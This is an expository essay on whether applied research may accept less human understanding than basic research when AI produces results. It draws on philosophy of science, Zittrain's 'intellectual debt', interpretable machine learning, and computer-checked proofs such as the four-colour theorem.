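# Efficiency and human understanding in AI-assisted research: should applied science accept less understanding than basic science?

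## What it means to understand a result, and how basic research differs from applied

Scientists want to predict what will happen, control it where they can, and understand why it happens. For a long time these aims mostly advanced together, because the people who produced a result had to reason their way to it. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now produce results before people understand them. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) recounts how the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 took a few hours to solve a combinatorics problem on which the computer scientist Donald Knuth had spent several weeks. But when an AI program designs a new physics experiment, physicists usually take weeks to work out why the design succeeds, according to *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026).

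Under one proposed rule, the basic–applied split, applied research may trade human understanding for efficiency but basic research may not. Whether this is a good rule depends first on what understanding is and whether anyone can tell the two kinds of research apart.

### Predicting, controlling and understanding

Suppose a builder wants to know how much weight a wooden beam can carry at its middle when its ends rest on two walls. She cuts pine beams, all 5 centimetres wide and 10 centimetres deep, to different lengths and loads them until they break. They break at about 600 kilograms when the span is 2 metres, 400 when it is 3 metres and 300 when it is 4 metres. She divides these loads by four to be safe and writes 150, 100 and 75 kilograms in a table.

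She can use the table to predict that a span of 2.5 metres, which lies between two tested lengths, should safely carry about 125 kilograms. She can also use it to control how much a floor will hold. If the floor has to bear 140 kilograms at one point, she keeps the span to 2 metres. She can do both without knowing why longer beams are weaker.

Then a customer asks for a beam 20 centimetres deep. The table has no entry for it, and the natural guess (twice the wood, twice the load) gives 300 kilograms over 2 metres. The guess is wrong by half, as anyone who knows the theory of bending can work out. When a beam sags, the fibres along its bottom edge stretch, those along its top edge shorten, and those midway between hardly change. The stretched and squeezed fibres resist the load, and they resist it with more leverage the farther apart they are. Doubling the depth doubles the amount of wood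 that pulls and pushes, and it also doubles the leverage, so the beam carries four times as much: 600 kilograms, with the same safety margin. For a rectangular beam loaded at its centre the formula is

P = 2sbh² / 3L

where P is the breaking load, b the width, h the depth, L the span and s the stress at which the wood fails. The L in the denominator reproduces the builder's three measurements. The h² covers sizes she never tested, and also a mistake she might easily make. If she lays one of her own beams flat, so that it is 10 centimetres wide and 5 deep, b doubles while h² falls to a quarter. The same piece of timber now breaks at 300 kilograms over 2 metres. Anyone who still relied on the table's 150 would have lost half the safety margin without noticing.

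The theory also comes with conditions that show where a beam might fail. A builder with only a table finds this out when a beam breaks. The formula assumes sound wood and a beam that is long compared with its depth. A knot on the bottom edge at mid-span is dangerous because the fibres stretch most there, while the same knot halfway up matters far less. A short, deep beam may split along its length before it reaches the load in the formula.

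Understanding a result, then, means being able to say why it holds, predict roughly what follows from it in new situations, and notice when it fails. The builder's difficulty with the deep beam closely resembles a problem in AI. When a situation lies outside a model's training data, meaning it is unlike those the model learned from, the model's past accuracy is weak evidence that it will be right.

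Within the range she tested, the table may well still be more accurate than the formula, because it already reflects the quirks of her supplier's pine. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao, 2026) argues that prediction, explanation, manipulation and understanding are related, but that one can be present without another. For example, an accurate model may explain nothing, and a good explanation may give no usable forecast. The paper also treats understanding as a matter of degree, which seems right, since an engineer who can explain why beams bend but not why they split still understands a good deal about them.

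### De Regt's criterion, and how understanding differs from knowing that something is true

A test for understanding should not depend on whether someone feels enlightened. The best-known test comes from the Dutch philosopher Henk de Regt. *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003), which he wrote with the physicist and philosopher Dennis Dieks, gives an early version. In its later form, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can "recognize qualitatively characteristic consequences" of it "without performing exact calculations". An engineer who has grasped the theory of bending passes because she sees at once, without numbers, that a beam is weaker when laid flat, and that the wood near the middle line carries so little stress that much of it could be cut away.

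The test applies to theories. For a phenomenon to count as understood, de Regt also requires an explanation that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and does not contradict itself. De Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific understanding across disciplines*, tried the account on nine fields. It fits chemistry well, where researchers judge whether two molecules will react by picturing how the regions occupied by their electrons overlap. Engineers do something similar when they reason from a drawing of a building that software has coloured by calculated stress. Neuroscience has many models but few general theories, so de Regt and his colleagues favour widening the criterion from theories to representations of any kind. This matters for AI because researchers can then ask whether people can roughly foresee what a model will do.

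Passing the test is sufficient for intelligibility but not necessary, so a field may have other ways of showing that it has understood something. Whether a person passes also depends on skill and training, so a theory can be unintelligible to one generation and routine for the next. A reviewer of de Regt's 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, pointed out in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that "just-so stories", explanations made up to fit the facts, seem able to satisfy all his conditions. The worry is fair, because people can reason fluently with a bad theory, and ease of use alone will not show that the theory is bad. This is one reason to count noticing failure, along with foresight, as part of understanding.

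Knowing that a result is true is different from understanding it. Someone can know it is true because an expert said so, a table lists it, or a computer has checked it. For example, the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n is n(n+1)/2. One proof checks that the formula works for n = 1 and that, if it works for any number, it works for the next. Every step is correct, but a reader may still have no idea where the formula came from. Another proof pairs the first number with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on. Each pair adds up to n+1, and there are n/2 pairs (for odd n, the middle number counts as half a pair), which gives the formula. A reader of this proof can immediately use the same method to add up any evenly spaced list, such as 5, 10, 15 and so on to 500. According to de Regt and colleagues, all proofs show that a theorem is true, and explanatory proofs also show why.

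A verified result is one that someone has checked by the field's accepted means, whether or not anyone can explain it. Those means might be repeated measurement, a clinical trial or a formal proof, which is written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. An understood result is a verified result that people can also explain, defend and challenge, though not every user needs to be able to do so. Builders have long worked from tables without knowing the theory behind them, and they were comfortable doing so because some engineer did know it. For some AI results, no one has that knowledge.

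### What makes a result opaque

The usual reason for that absence is opacity. A model or result is opaque when people cannot follow its inner steps well enough to explain the output. The philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gave the definition that most later writers start from. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether to believe the outcome. It is *essentially* opaque if the person could not know them all, given the kind of being the person is. A long proof is opaque to a student only until she reads it, but a large simulation stays opaque because its computations are too fast and too numerous for any person or group to retrace in practice.

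Taken strictly, the definition makes a method opaque if even one relevant step is unknown, so almost any serious computation qualifies. Claus Beisbart has proposed a graded version, in which a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This version is more useful for comparing cases because it allows one method to be more opaque than another.

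Neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, are opaque in their own way. A network consists of layers of simple units joined by numerical weights, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, draws two problems from Humphreys's later writing on the subject. People cannot follow in detail how the network builds its model, and they often cannot tell what the finished model's internal representations refer to. Ratti contrasts this with older practice in psychiatry, where a specialist would pick out features of a brain scan, such as the thickness of the cortex, that already meant something in the field. When the network constructs its own features, people may be unable to tell whether they correspond to anything medical. One known consequence is the shortcut, in which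 a network sorts images into cancer and non-cancer by some non-medical detail in the picture, so its accuracy looks excellent until that detail is missing. Ratti does not share Humphreys's pessimism, however, and argues that scientists keep meaningful control over other parts of the process.

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) notes that people can establish that a method is reliable without understanding how it works. Philosophers have long made the same point about microscopes. Trust in an opaque method can therefore be justified, and the method can yield verified results.

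People can sometimes understand a result even when the model that produced it is opaque. Suppose a neural network proposes a new shape for a beam. No one can retrace how the network arrived at it, but an engineer can use the theory of bending to explain why the shape is strong. The reverse also happens. A mathematician may be able to read every line of a short program that checks ten thousand cases one by one and finds no exceptions, yet still have no idea why there are none. Jeannot considers it more serious not to understand a result than not to understand the model behind it. He writes that the difficulty of interpreting AI models is a known limitation, whereas scientists could not argue about or extend theories that people cannot follow, or know when to stop trusting them.

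The two gaps are hardest to separate when a model produces only predictions. People can study a proposed beam or a proof without examining the model that produced it, but forecasts give them much less to study. Anyone who wants to know why the forecasts are right will probably have to look inside the model.

### Basic and applied research

The standard definitions of basic and applied research come from the *Frascati Manual 2015* of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy. Governments use the manual to measure what they spend on research and development. The manual defines basic research as experimental or theoretical work done primarily to gain new knowledge of the foundations of phenomena and observable facts, with no particular use in view. Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but primarily for a specific practical aim. A third category, experimental development,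 covers making and improving products and processes. For example, studying a class of polymer-building reactions under various conditions is basic research, while tuning one of those reactions to produce a plastic of a particular strength is applied research.

Basic and applied research differ in purpose rather than discipline or method, and the same laboratory may do both with the same staff. The OECD accepts that some projects combine the two, such as the search for a treatment during an epidemic. It does not define applied research as needing less explanation than basic research, so that claim needs a separate argument. The OECD's manual does require the results of both to be transferable, so that they do not remain only in the researchers' heads. But a result can be transferable without being understood, as when one laboratory gives another a trained neural network that neither understands.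 The manual also requires a human researcher's contribution for a project to count as research and development, so a fully automated project would fall outside the 2015 definition.

The political scientist Donald Stokes (1997), in *Pasteur's Quadrant*, thought it misleading to oppose basic and applied science. He was criticizing Vannevar Bush, the engineer whose report *Science, the Endless Frontier* set the two apart and shaped American research funding after the Second World War. Klahr (2019), in *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant*, quotes Stokes's thesis that the actual experience of science does not match the belief that "the goals of understanding and use are inherently in conflict." Stokes instead classified research by two separate questions: does it seek fundamental understanding, and does it have a use in view?

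| | No use in view | Use in view |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | Niels Bohr, modelling the atom | Louis Pasteur, studying fermentation and disease |
| **Does not seek it** | No named example; a systematic guide to birds comes close | Thomas Edison, developing the electric light |

Pasteur is the important case because his research was both basic and applied. While working to improve processes for French makers of wine, beer and vinegar, he showed what microbes do in fermentation and discovered that some organisms live without oxygen. Klahr stresses that Stokes did not rank Pasteur's quadrant above the others, but its existence makes it hard to divide research into basic and applied. A rule that accepts less understanding in applied science than in basic science is clear for Bohr's basic research and Edison's applied research, but it sets conflicting standards for Pasteur's.

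A LessWrong essay, also titled *Pasteur's Quadrant*, argues that a project has one goal at any given moment, and that people like Pasteur or the inventors of the transistor switched quickly between discovery and invention. If so, a team could accept less understanding in the applied steps of a project without classifying the whole project as applied. But a gap in understanding outlasts the step in which the team accepted it. For example, a brewer's consultant may be trying to explain in June something he could reasonably leave unexplained in March.

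Krenn and Champion imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle physics experiment, every chemical reaction and the function of every protein. They write that scientists would not be satisfied with it and would want to understand how it reached its predictions. A patient waiting for a drug might be satisfied. The argument that applied science should accept less human understanding than basic science, in exchange for speed, starts from that difference. Seven cases, from pure mathematics through weather, proteins, drugs and materials to research on AI itself, bear on whether the difference justifies a general rule. For each case, one has to ask what people gained, what they did not understand, what they lost as a result, and whether understanding came later.

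## The argument for accepting less understanding in applied research

The case for the basic–applied split rests on three premises:

1. People judge applied research by whether its results work, and they can test that without knowing why the results work.
2. Delay in applied research costs lives or money.
3. Basic research exists to produce understanding, so a result that nobody can explain falls short of its aim.

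If all three are true, an applied team that stops to explain a working result spends time on something its goal did not require. Explanation is what basic research is meant to produce, so a basic team that skips it saves time only by leaving the work unfinished.

Few writers state the whole rule explicitly. The closest statement comes from the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick and the psychologist Samuel Gershman in *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), a debate between four groups of researchers. They argue that prediction without human insight "might be fine" in engineering, but that basic science has to keep human understanding as its goal. Other writers defend individual premises, and some of them would not accept the conclusion.

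### Support for the premises

In cancer genomics, the study of tumours through their DNA, researchers can test results they cannot explain. Biologists explain a cancer by describing its mechanism, meaning which molecules act on which and in what order. Ratti argues that accurate machine-learning models are too large and complex for anyone to translate into such a description. This opacity prevents explanation, but it does little harm if the aim is to sort tumours into molecular types, because researchers can compare the models' groups with clinical and laboratory measurements.

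But testing only covers the conditions that someone tested. *AI for Science* (2026), a set of workshop slides by the machine-learning researchers Lawrence and Lillicrap, distinguishes operational understanding, which is being able to use a result safely and know when it fails, from mechanistic understanding, which is having a causal account of it. The premise doesn't separate the two. At best, it shows that applied researchers can do without the causal account. They still have to notice failures, and people often know where to look because they have a causal account. So applied researchers can give up the causal account only if they keep some other way to catch mistakes.

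The harm from delay is easiest to see in medicine. In his 2019 essay *Intellectual Debt*, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain writes that only "the consummate pedant" would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. Aspirin was discovered in 1897, and anyone who insisted on an explanation before taking it would have waited until 1995. Zittrain is mostly worried about unexplained answers, so his support for this premise carries some weight.

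The premise about basic research has the most defenders. Krenn and Champion meant their oracle, which predicts everything but explains nothing, to bring out the same intuition. The physicist Iulia Georgescu, in *Science Needs Scientists* (2026), expects AI to produce more discoveries but writes that "to discover is not to understand." She builds on de Regt's point that a theory is intelligible only to people with the skill to use it. If he is right, a machine cannot understand a theory for scientists, because they acquire that skill by working with the theory themselves.

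### Whether the line holds

Pasteur's work was both basic and applied, but a defender of the rule can apply it to each use of a result rather than to whole projects. Under this version, a hospital could use an opaque tumour classifier to help choose a treatment, but a biologist could not present the same classifier as an explanation of why tumours grow. This seems a good answer for any single result at a given time.

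The argument for accepting less understanding is less convincing over a period of years, because tools can change what a field tries to do. Ratti observes that molecular biologists have traditionally looked for mechanisms. Machine learning is good at classification but poor at finding mechanisms, so biologists who adopt it tend to drift towards classification and the standards used to judge classifiers. Zittrain expects a similar drift between institutions. Companies hold much of the data needed for useful predictions, and they may be satisfied with answers that lack a theory. If they publish neither the answers nor the tools, academics will not know there is anything to explain. Public funders who reward answers will also push academics towards answers without theory.

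If this is right, accepting less understanding only in applied research could shrink basic research too. Ratti argues from one field and Zittrain was making a forecast, so neither shows how large the effect is. But anyone defending different standards for applied and basic research cannot assume that basic research will be unaffected.

### Intellectual debt

Zittrain uses the term "intellectual debt" for what builds up when people use answers before anyone can explain them. As with a loan, the benefit comes first. People can work out the explanation later, but sometimes they never do. Zittrain describes three dangers. One is the drift away from basic science, and the other two concern failures that nobody foresees.

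People cannot predict how an unexplained answer will work in unusual situations. Students at MIT altered the pixels of a cat photograph so slightly that it looked the same to a human, and Google's image recogniser classified it as guacamole with complete confidence. They also painted a model turtle so that the program classified it as a rifle from every angle. The program had been very accurate on ordinary pictures, and that record gave no sign of the weakness.

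The other danger is that unexplained answers interact. Zittrain gives the example of a used book about the genetics of flies, which the biologist Michael Eisen found on Amazon in 2011 for just over $1.7 million. Two sellers were setting their prices by formula. Each day, one set its price at 99.83 per cent of the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other charged 127.059 per cent of the first seller's price, probably because it had no copy and planned to buy the first seller's if an order came in. Together, the formulas raised both prices by about 27 per cent a day (0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268). At that rate, a $50 book passes $1.7 million in a little over six weeks.

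Drugs raise the same problem on a larger scale, because there are too many combinations to test. Ten drugs make 45 possible pairs and a hundred make 4,950, not counting combinations of three or more. A pharmacologist who knows how two drugs act can at least guess whether they are dangerous together. When the mechanisms are unknown, Zittrain writes, people find out which combinations are dangerous once the drugs are on sale and bad things start happening.

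The book example also supports the other side. Both pricing rules were simple, yet together they produced an absurd result. Understanding each part does not guarantee that anyone will foresee what the parts will do in combination. The rules' simplicity did make the fault easy to diagnose, because Eisen could work out both from a few days of prices. He might not have been able to do this if the prices had come from two opaque models.

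Zittrain would let people keep using answers they can't explain, but he proposes a collective balance sheet, a record of where those answers are in use, so that researchers can first explain the ones that look most precarious. To make the record possible, companies whose systems have enough public use might have to deposit their data and algorithms where academics could study them. Some answers, such as a good pizza topping invented by an AI system, would never need explaining, while health predictions would. Applied research could still go ahead without an explanation under this scheme, but someone would have to keep track of what remained unexplained, and basic researchers would presumably do much of the explaining.

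### High stakes, and whether opacity buys accuracy

Pizza and health are both applied, which suggests that the split between basic and applied science may be the wrong distinction. A wrong theory of how galaxies form may set astronomers back some years, but a wrong rule for dosing a drug may kill patients. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and a co-author, draws the line by stakes. People can tolerate mistakes that do no lasting harm, but for high-stakes decisions they should always try to build an interpretable model, one that shows the reasoning behind each prediction, that is as accurate as the opaque one. As a rule for science, this comes close to reversing the split, because it would allow opaque models in astronomy but not in hospitals.

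Following the advice sacrifices nothing if interpretable models are as accurate, and Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that they often are. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms her team tried on a fixed set of data differed by at most 1 per cent. The larger gains came from models the team could read, which helped them find errors in the data and false assumptions about how it was collected. Her best-known case is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs, but a list of three rules based on age and past crimes is about as accurate. Having more inputs also makes mistakes more likely. If clerks mistype one entry in a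 hundred, nearly three-quarters of forms with 130 entries will contain an error.

Later comparisons mostly find that interpretable models are slightly less accurate. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the black box had an AUC of 0.917 and the interpretable model 0.900. The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews mixed results, including a study of 16 pharmaceutical classification tasks in which opaque models did better by a limited margin and a study of public policy that found no direct trade-off. Interpretable models can also require more computing. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on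 216 datasets and found that models built to be as sparse as possible took much longer to train.

This evidence comes largely from tabular data, where each column already has a meaning, and Rudin makes her claim most firmly for such data. She accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, where interpretability is harder even to define. Much of the science that AI has changed deals with images, sequences and molecular structures, so her finding may not apply there. Readable models also do not explain the world, since three rules about age and past crimes do not show why people reoffend. But they do help people notice failures. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know about this omission, which would be hard to miss in a list of three rules.

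So applied researchers should check that they are getting something for the understanding they give up. Sometimes they will be getting very little.

### Weighing delay against failure

Where there is a real trade, people have to compare the cost of waiting with the cost of being wrong. The following calculation comes from no published source and uses invented numbers. Suppose a result would bring a benefit B every year, and that understanding it would take d years. Using it now gains B × d compared with waiting. Suppose also that it might fail badly and do harm H, with probability p₀ if people use it without understanding and p₁ if they understand it first. Waiting then reduces the expected harm by (p₀ − p₁) × H. Using the result now is better if

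B × d > (p₀ − p₁) × H

A hypothetical treatment would save 1,000 lives a year and take five years to understand. Understanding it would cut the probability of a serious failure from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, but starting now would save 5,000 extra lives. If a failure would kill 20,000 people, waiting would save an average of 0.08 × 20,000 = 1,600 lives, so it is better to start now. Waiting is better only if a failure would kill more than 62,500 people. If it would kill 100,000, for example, waiting would save an average of 8,000.

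The formula is the same for basic and applied research. Applied work tends to have both a large B and a large H, which is why the argument that delay does harm and the argument that errors do harm can both sound right. They support opposite conclusions, and which is stronger depends on the numbers in each case. In much basic research, B and H are both close to zero, so the formula gives almost no guidance. The decision then depends on how much people value the understanding itself, which the formula leaves out.

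The formula also leaves out ways to reduce H, such as monitoring to catch failures early and starting with a few users. It omits reversibility too. A hospital can switch off a diagnostic program in an afternoon, but asbestos is still in buildings decades after people learned what it does. People can also study a result while they use it, so they seldom have to choose between using it now and understanding it first. Nor does the formula address whether they should use the result at all. The treatment's 10 per cent chance of killing 100,000 people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, which cancels ten years of benefit, so it should not be used if a better treatment is likely within the decade.

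The biggest difficulty is estimating p₀, because people have to judge how likely a result is to fail without knowing why it works. A wrong estimate can change the answer. If the true probability in the example is 30 per cent rather than 10, waiting is better even when a failure would kill only 20,000 people, by 5,600 lives to 5,000.

### Opaque tools in basic research

Other objections are to requiring more understanding in basic research. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Eamon Duede (2022) argues that scientists can use a completely opaque model in basic work without weakening their conclusions. He relies on an old distinction in the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, where people come up with an idea, and the context of justification, where they show that it is right. Opacity matters much less when scientists use the model's output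 only to decide what to investigate than when they treat it as the finding.

His first case is from knot theory. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space. Some of its properties are geometric and describe the space around the loop, while others are algebraic, such as a whole number called the signature. Mathematicians suspected a connection between the two kinds but did not know what form it took. A team trained a neural network to predict the signature from the geometric properties, and it was right about 78 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for chance. Some connection had to exist. The team then measured how strongly the network's error responded to small changes in each input, and found that three inputs mattered most. From these the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the slope, and guessed how it was related to the signature. They constructed knots that broke their first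 guess, revised it, and proved that for every hyperbolic knot K (a large class of knots)

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c × vol(K) / inj(K)³

where σ is the signature, vol the volume of the space around the knot, inj a measure of how narrow that space becomes, and c a fixed number. In other words, twice the signature is never very far from the slope unless the surrounding space is large or very narrow somewhere. The proof does not depend on the network at all. Someone who had never heard of the network could check it.

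Duede's second case has held up less well. A network trained on past earthquakes predicted where aftershocks would occur with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the standard theory. By comparing its forecasts with known physical quantities, the researchers identified three measures of stress that explained most of its behavior. But Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, matched the 0.85 with a formula that had two adjustable numbers, compared with the network's 13,451. They reached 0.86 using only the distance from the fault rupture and how far the fault had slipped. They also noted that members of the same team had already found the useful stress measures in 2017, without deep learning. The physics may be sound, but the network was hardly needed to find it. Rudin's advice to try a simple model is meant for cases like this.

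Oh and Jin (2026) show in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* why explaining the network cannot replace the separate justification. Scientists can check that a model's predictions match what happens and that an explanation matches the model, but neither check shows that the model works the way the phenomenon does. For example, a model could predict aftershocks from a quantity that merely accompanies the real cause, and a faithful explanation of the model would then identify that quantity instead of the cause. Such explanations can suggest hypotheses, which scientists still have to test by other means.

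A defender of the split can accept all of this. The rule can allow opaque tools in basic research, as long as researchers go on to try to understand the output. In *A panel discussion on AI for science* (Zhao, 2024), the materials scientist David Srolovitz describes coming to a similar view. He used to think of AI as "anti-scientific" because it gave answers without understanding. He now compares trustworthy AI answers to simulations, which let a theorist see the solution before developing the theory.

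Georgescu describes an early example of such a peek. In 1953 Enrico Fermi, John Pasta, Stanislaw Ulam and Mary Tsingou used a computer at Los Alamos to simulate a chain of masses joined by slightly irregular springs. They expected the energy to spread evenly along the chain. Instead, it spread out, came back and spread out again. The puzzle later helped lead to the discovery of solitons, waves that keep their shape as they travel. The unexplained result was clearly worth having in basic research because physicists tried to explain it.

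### What the public pays for

Premise 3 is that understanding is the purpose of basic research, but the people who pay for the research may have another purpose. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* (2026) compares budgets. The American government's arts agency receives about $200 million a year, while its two main funders of science together receive more than $50 billion. An appreciation for beautiful explanations does not account for this 250-fold difference. If AI can deliver drugs and treatments for seizures without explanations, the public will probably be content.

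The same article replies that understanding generalises in a way that prediction does not. It cites an experiment in which a model predicted simulated planetary orbits accurately without having learned the law of gravity. It also cites David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's discovery that cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles. This gave neuroscientists the idea of a hierarchy of feature detectors, which they applied to other senses and which inspired the neural networks that now dominate computer vision. A table predicting how each cell would fire might have been just as accurate, but it probably would not have led to these developments.

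This is a good reason to fund basic research, but it changes the argument for the split. If understanding matters because it leads to useful results in new settings, it also matters in applied work whenever someone wants to use a drug or material outside the conditions in which it was tested. Basic and applied research would then differ in how soon they need the understanding. Someone who values understanding for its own sake can keep the sharper distinction, but will find it harder to justify the budget figures.

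### Two ways to reject the split

Some people would give up understanding in basic research too, if it slowed the work down. They often start from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton reviews seventy years of AI research and finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs, which helped at first, but general methods that relied on search, learning and increasing computing power later overtook them. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 depended on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game.

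Sutton writes about building AI systems and does not discuss whether scientists should be able to explain what those systems find. The computational biologist Matthew Carter, in *The Legibility Problem* (2026), extends the lesson to scientific research. He notes that a human and a chess engine playing together could once beat either alone, but the human now adds nothing. He expects that AI scientists will also do better without people involved. The writer Noah Smith (2026), in *A conversation with Claude*, adds a reason why people might not understand their findings. Human science looks for laws short enough to write down and pass on, but nature may also contain stable, useful patterns that are too complicated for anyone to hold in mind. Language seems to be one, since engineers have built programs that use it fluently without writing down its laws. If there are others in biology or materials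 science, requiring basic research to produce human understanding could leave them undiscovered.

Carter still thinks understanding is necessary, however. His legibility problem is the risk that AI-generated knowledge becomes incompatible with human understanding. A chess move works whether or not anyone can follow it, but a discovery has to pass through laboratories and regulators to become a therapy, a material or a policy. He writes that "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed." He does not want research to slow down, so he proposes building AI systems that explain findings and public repositories where people can examine them. The quoted sentence is too strong if it means that people need a full explanation, since, as Carter mentions, millions take metformin for diabetes without one. But they do need to know what the drug is for, who should take it and what to watch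 for. This need is a problem for the split between basic and applied science, because it arises in applied work, where understanding was supposed to matter less.

Others reject the split because they also oppose giving up understanding in applied work, at least on a large scale. Duede had defended opaque models as guides to discovery. *After science* (2025), which he wrote with the sociologist James Evans, considers what happens when people need only that guidance. It argues that people's ability to control nature is starting to outpace their understanding of it. In the past, curiosity led people to seek understanding, and control often followed. If control comes without understanding, whole areas of science may stop producing much understanding, and scientists may lose the curiosity that made them look for new questions. The split would not prevent this, because the curiosity that basic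 research depends on may come partly from unsolved applied problems.

Chess gives a little evidence against the fear. Engines have been far better than human players for years, but Carter reports that today's top grandmasters are stronger than any earlier generation, in part because they study what the engines do. However, grandmasters still have to play without help, which gives them a reason to learn from the engines. A scientist with a machine that answers every practical question would not have that reason.

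## Two computer-checked proofs: the four-colour theorem and the Riemann hypothesis

Pure mathematicians have accepted at least two famous results that they do not understand, although they rarely have an application in mind and so, under the basic–applied split, should be the least willing to do this. In 1976 a computer helped to prove the four-colour theorem by checking far more cases than a person could. In November 2026 a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was released as about 17 million lines of computer code, which nobody had read in full.

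### Colouring maps with four colours

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem at the University of Illinois in 1976.

Appel and Haken's proof works by contradiction. If some maps needed five colours, one of them would have the fewest countries possible, and four colours would be enough for every smaller map. Appel and Haken drew up a list of small clusters of countries, called configurations, and showed that this smallest map must contain at least one of them, which makes the list *unavoidable*. They also showed that every configuration on the list is *reducible*, which means that if four colours are enough for all smaller maps, they are enough for any map containing the configuration. The smallest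 five-colour map would therefore need only four colours, so it cannot exist.

The easiest reducible configuration is a country with three neighbours. Merge it with one neighbour, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back. Its neighbours use at most three colours, so one is left over. A country with four neighbours is harder, because the neighbours may be, in order around it, red, green, blue and yellow. In that case, start from the red neighbour and mark every country that a chain of red and blue countries connects to it. If the blue neighbour is not among them, swap red and blue in all the marked countries, and red becomes free for the country in the middle. If the blue neighbour is among them, the chain cuts the green neighbour off from the yellow one, so the same swap works with green and yellow.

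Every map has a country with five neighbours or fewer. If the trick also worked for five, the proof would fit on a page. The English lawyer Alfred Kempe thought in 1879 that it did, but Percy Heawood found the mistake eleven years later. Appel and Haken had to use a long list of larger configurations in place of the country with five neighbours.

To show that their list was unavoidable, Appel and Haken gave each country a charge of 6 minus its number of neighbours. When three countries meet at every corner of the map, and the outside counts as a country, these charges add up to 12. They then used more than 300 fixed rules to move charge between countries, which leaves the total unchanged. Since the total is positive, at least one country must end up with a positive charge, and they worked out what could surround such a country. They did much of this by hand.

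The computer tested whether the configurations were reducible. The largest were surrounded by a ring of 14 countries, which can be coloured in 199,291 ways, counting colourings that differ only in the names of the colours as the same. The program had to show that every colouring that could arise could be extended inwards, if necessary after swaps like Kempe's. The first list had more than 1,800 configurations, which Appel and Haken later cut to fewer than 1,500. The checking took about 1,200 hours of computer time.

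The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected, in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), that the four-colour proof was not a proof in the traditional sense. Mathematicians can survey a traditional proof, checking for themselves from beginning to end that it works, but nobody could do that with 1,200 hours of computation. He concluded that anyone who accepted the theorem was relying on something like an experiment, and was changing what "proof" meant.

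The geometer William Thurston explained the unease differently in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). He wrote that people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and the computer had not helped them do so. He thought the unease had little to do with doubts about the theorem. He measured mathematicians' success by "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly" about mathematics.

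Later events favour Thurston's explanation, because the dissatisfaction remained after mathematicians had removed the doubts. In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler proof, with 633 configurations and 32 rules for moving charge, but it still needed a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished a formal proof of about 60,000 lines in the language Coq, which meant a computer had checked the whole argument, including the parts once done by hand. No proof short enough for a person to survey has become established in the fifty years since 1976.

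People do understand a good deal about the theorem. A graph theorist can explain the proof's strategy and why any particular configuration is reducible. But nobody can explain why a complete list of such configurations exists, except by pointing out that someone found one. This gap has hindered mathematics little. In 1993 Robertson, Seymour and Thomas used the four-colour theorem, without needing to know why it is true, to prove the next case of Hadwiger's conjecture, which extends the colouring question from maps to networks of every kind.

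### What the Riemann hypothesis states, and how its proof appeared

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a simple formula estimates how many there are up to any given number. There are 455,052,511 primes below 10 billion, and the estimate is about 3,100 too high. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error is always at most roughly the square root of the number counted up to. At 10 billion, this means an error of less than 92,000.

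Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859 in terms of the zeta function, which extends the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

to complex numbers, numbers with a real and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis says that all its other zeros have real part exactly ½. Each zero adds a wave to the count of primes, and the farther the zero lies to the right, the larger the wave grows. A generalised version makes the same claim about related functions, which describe the primes in sequences such as 7, 17, 27, 37.

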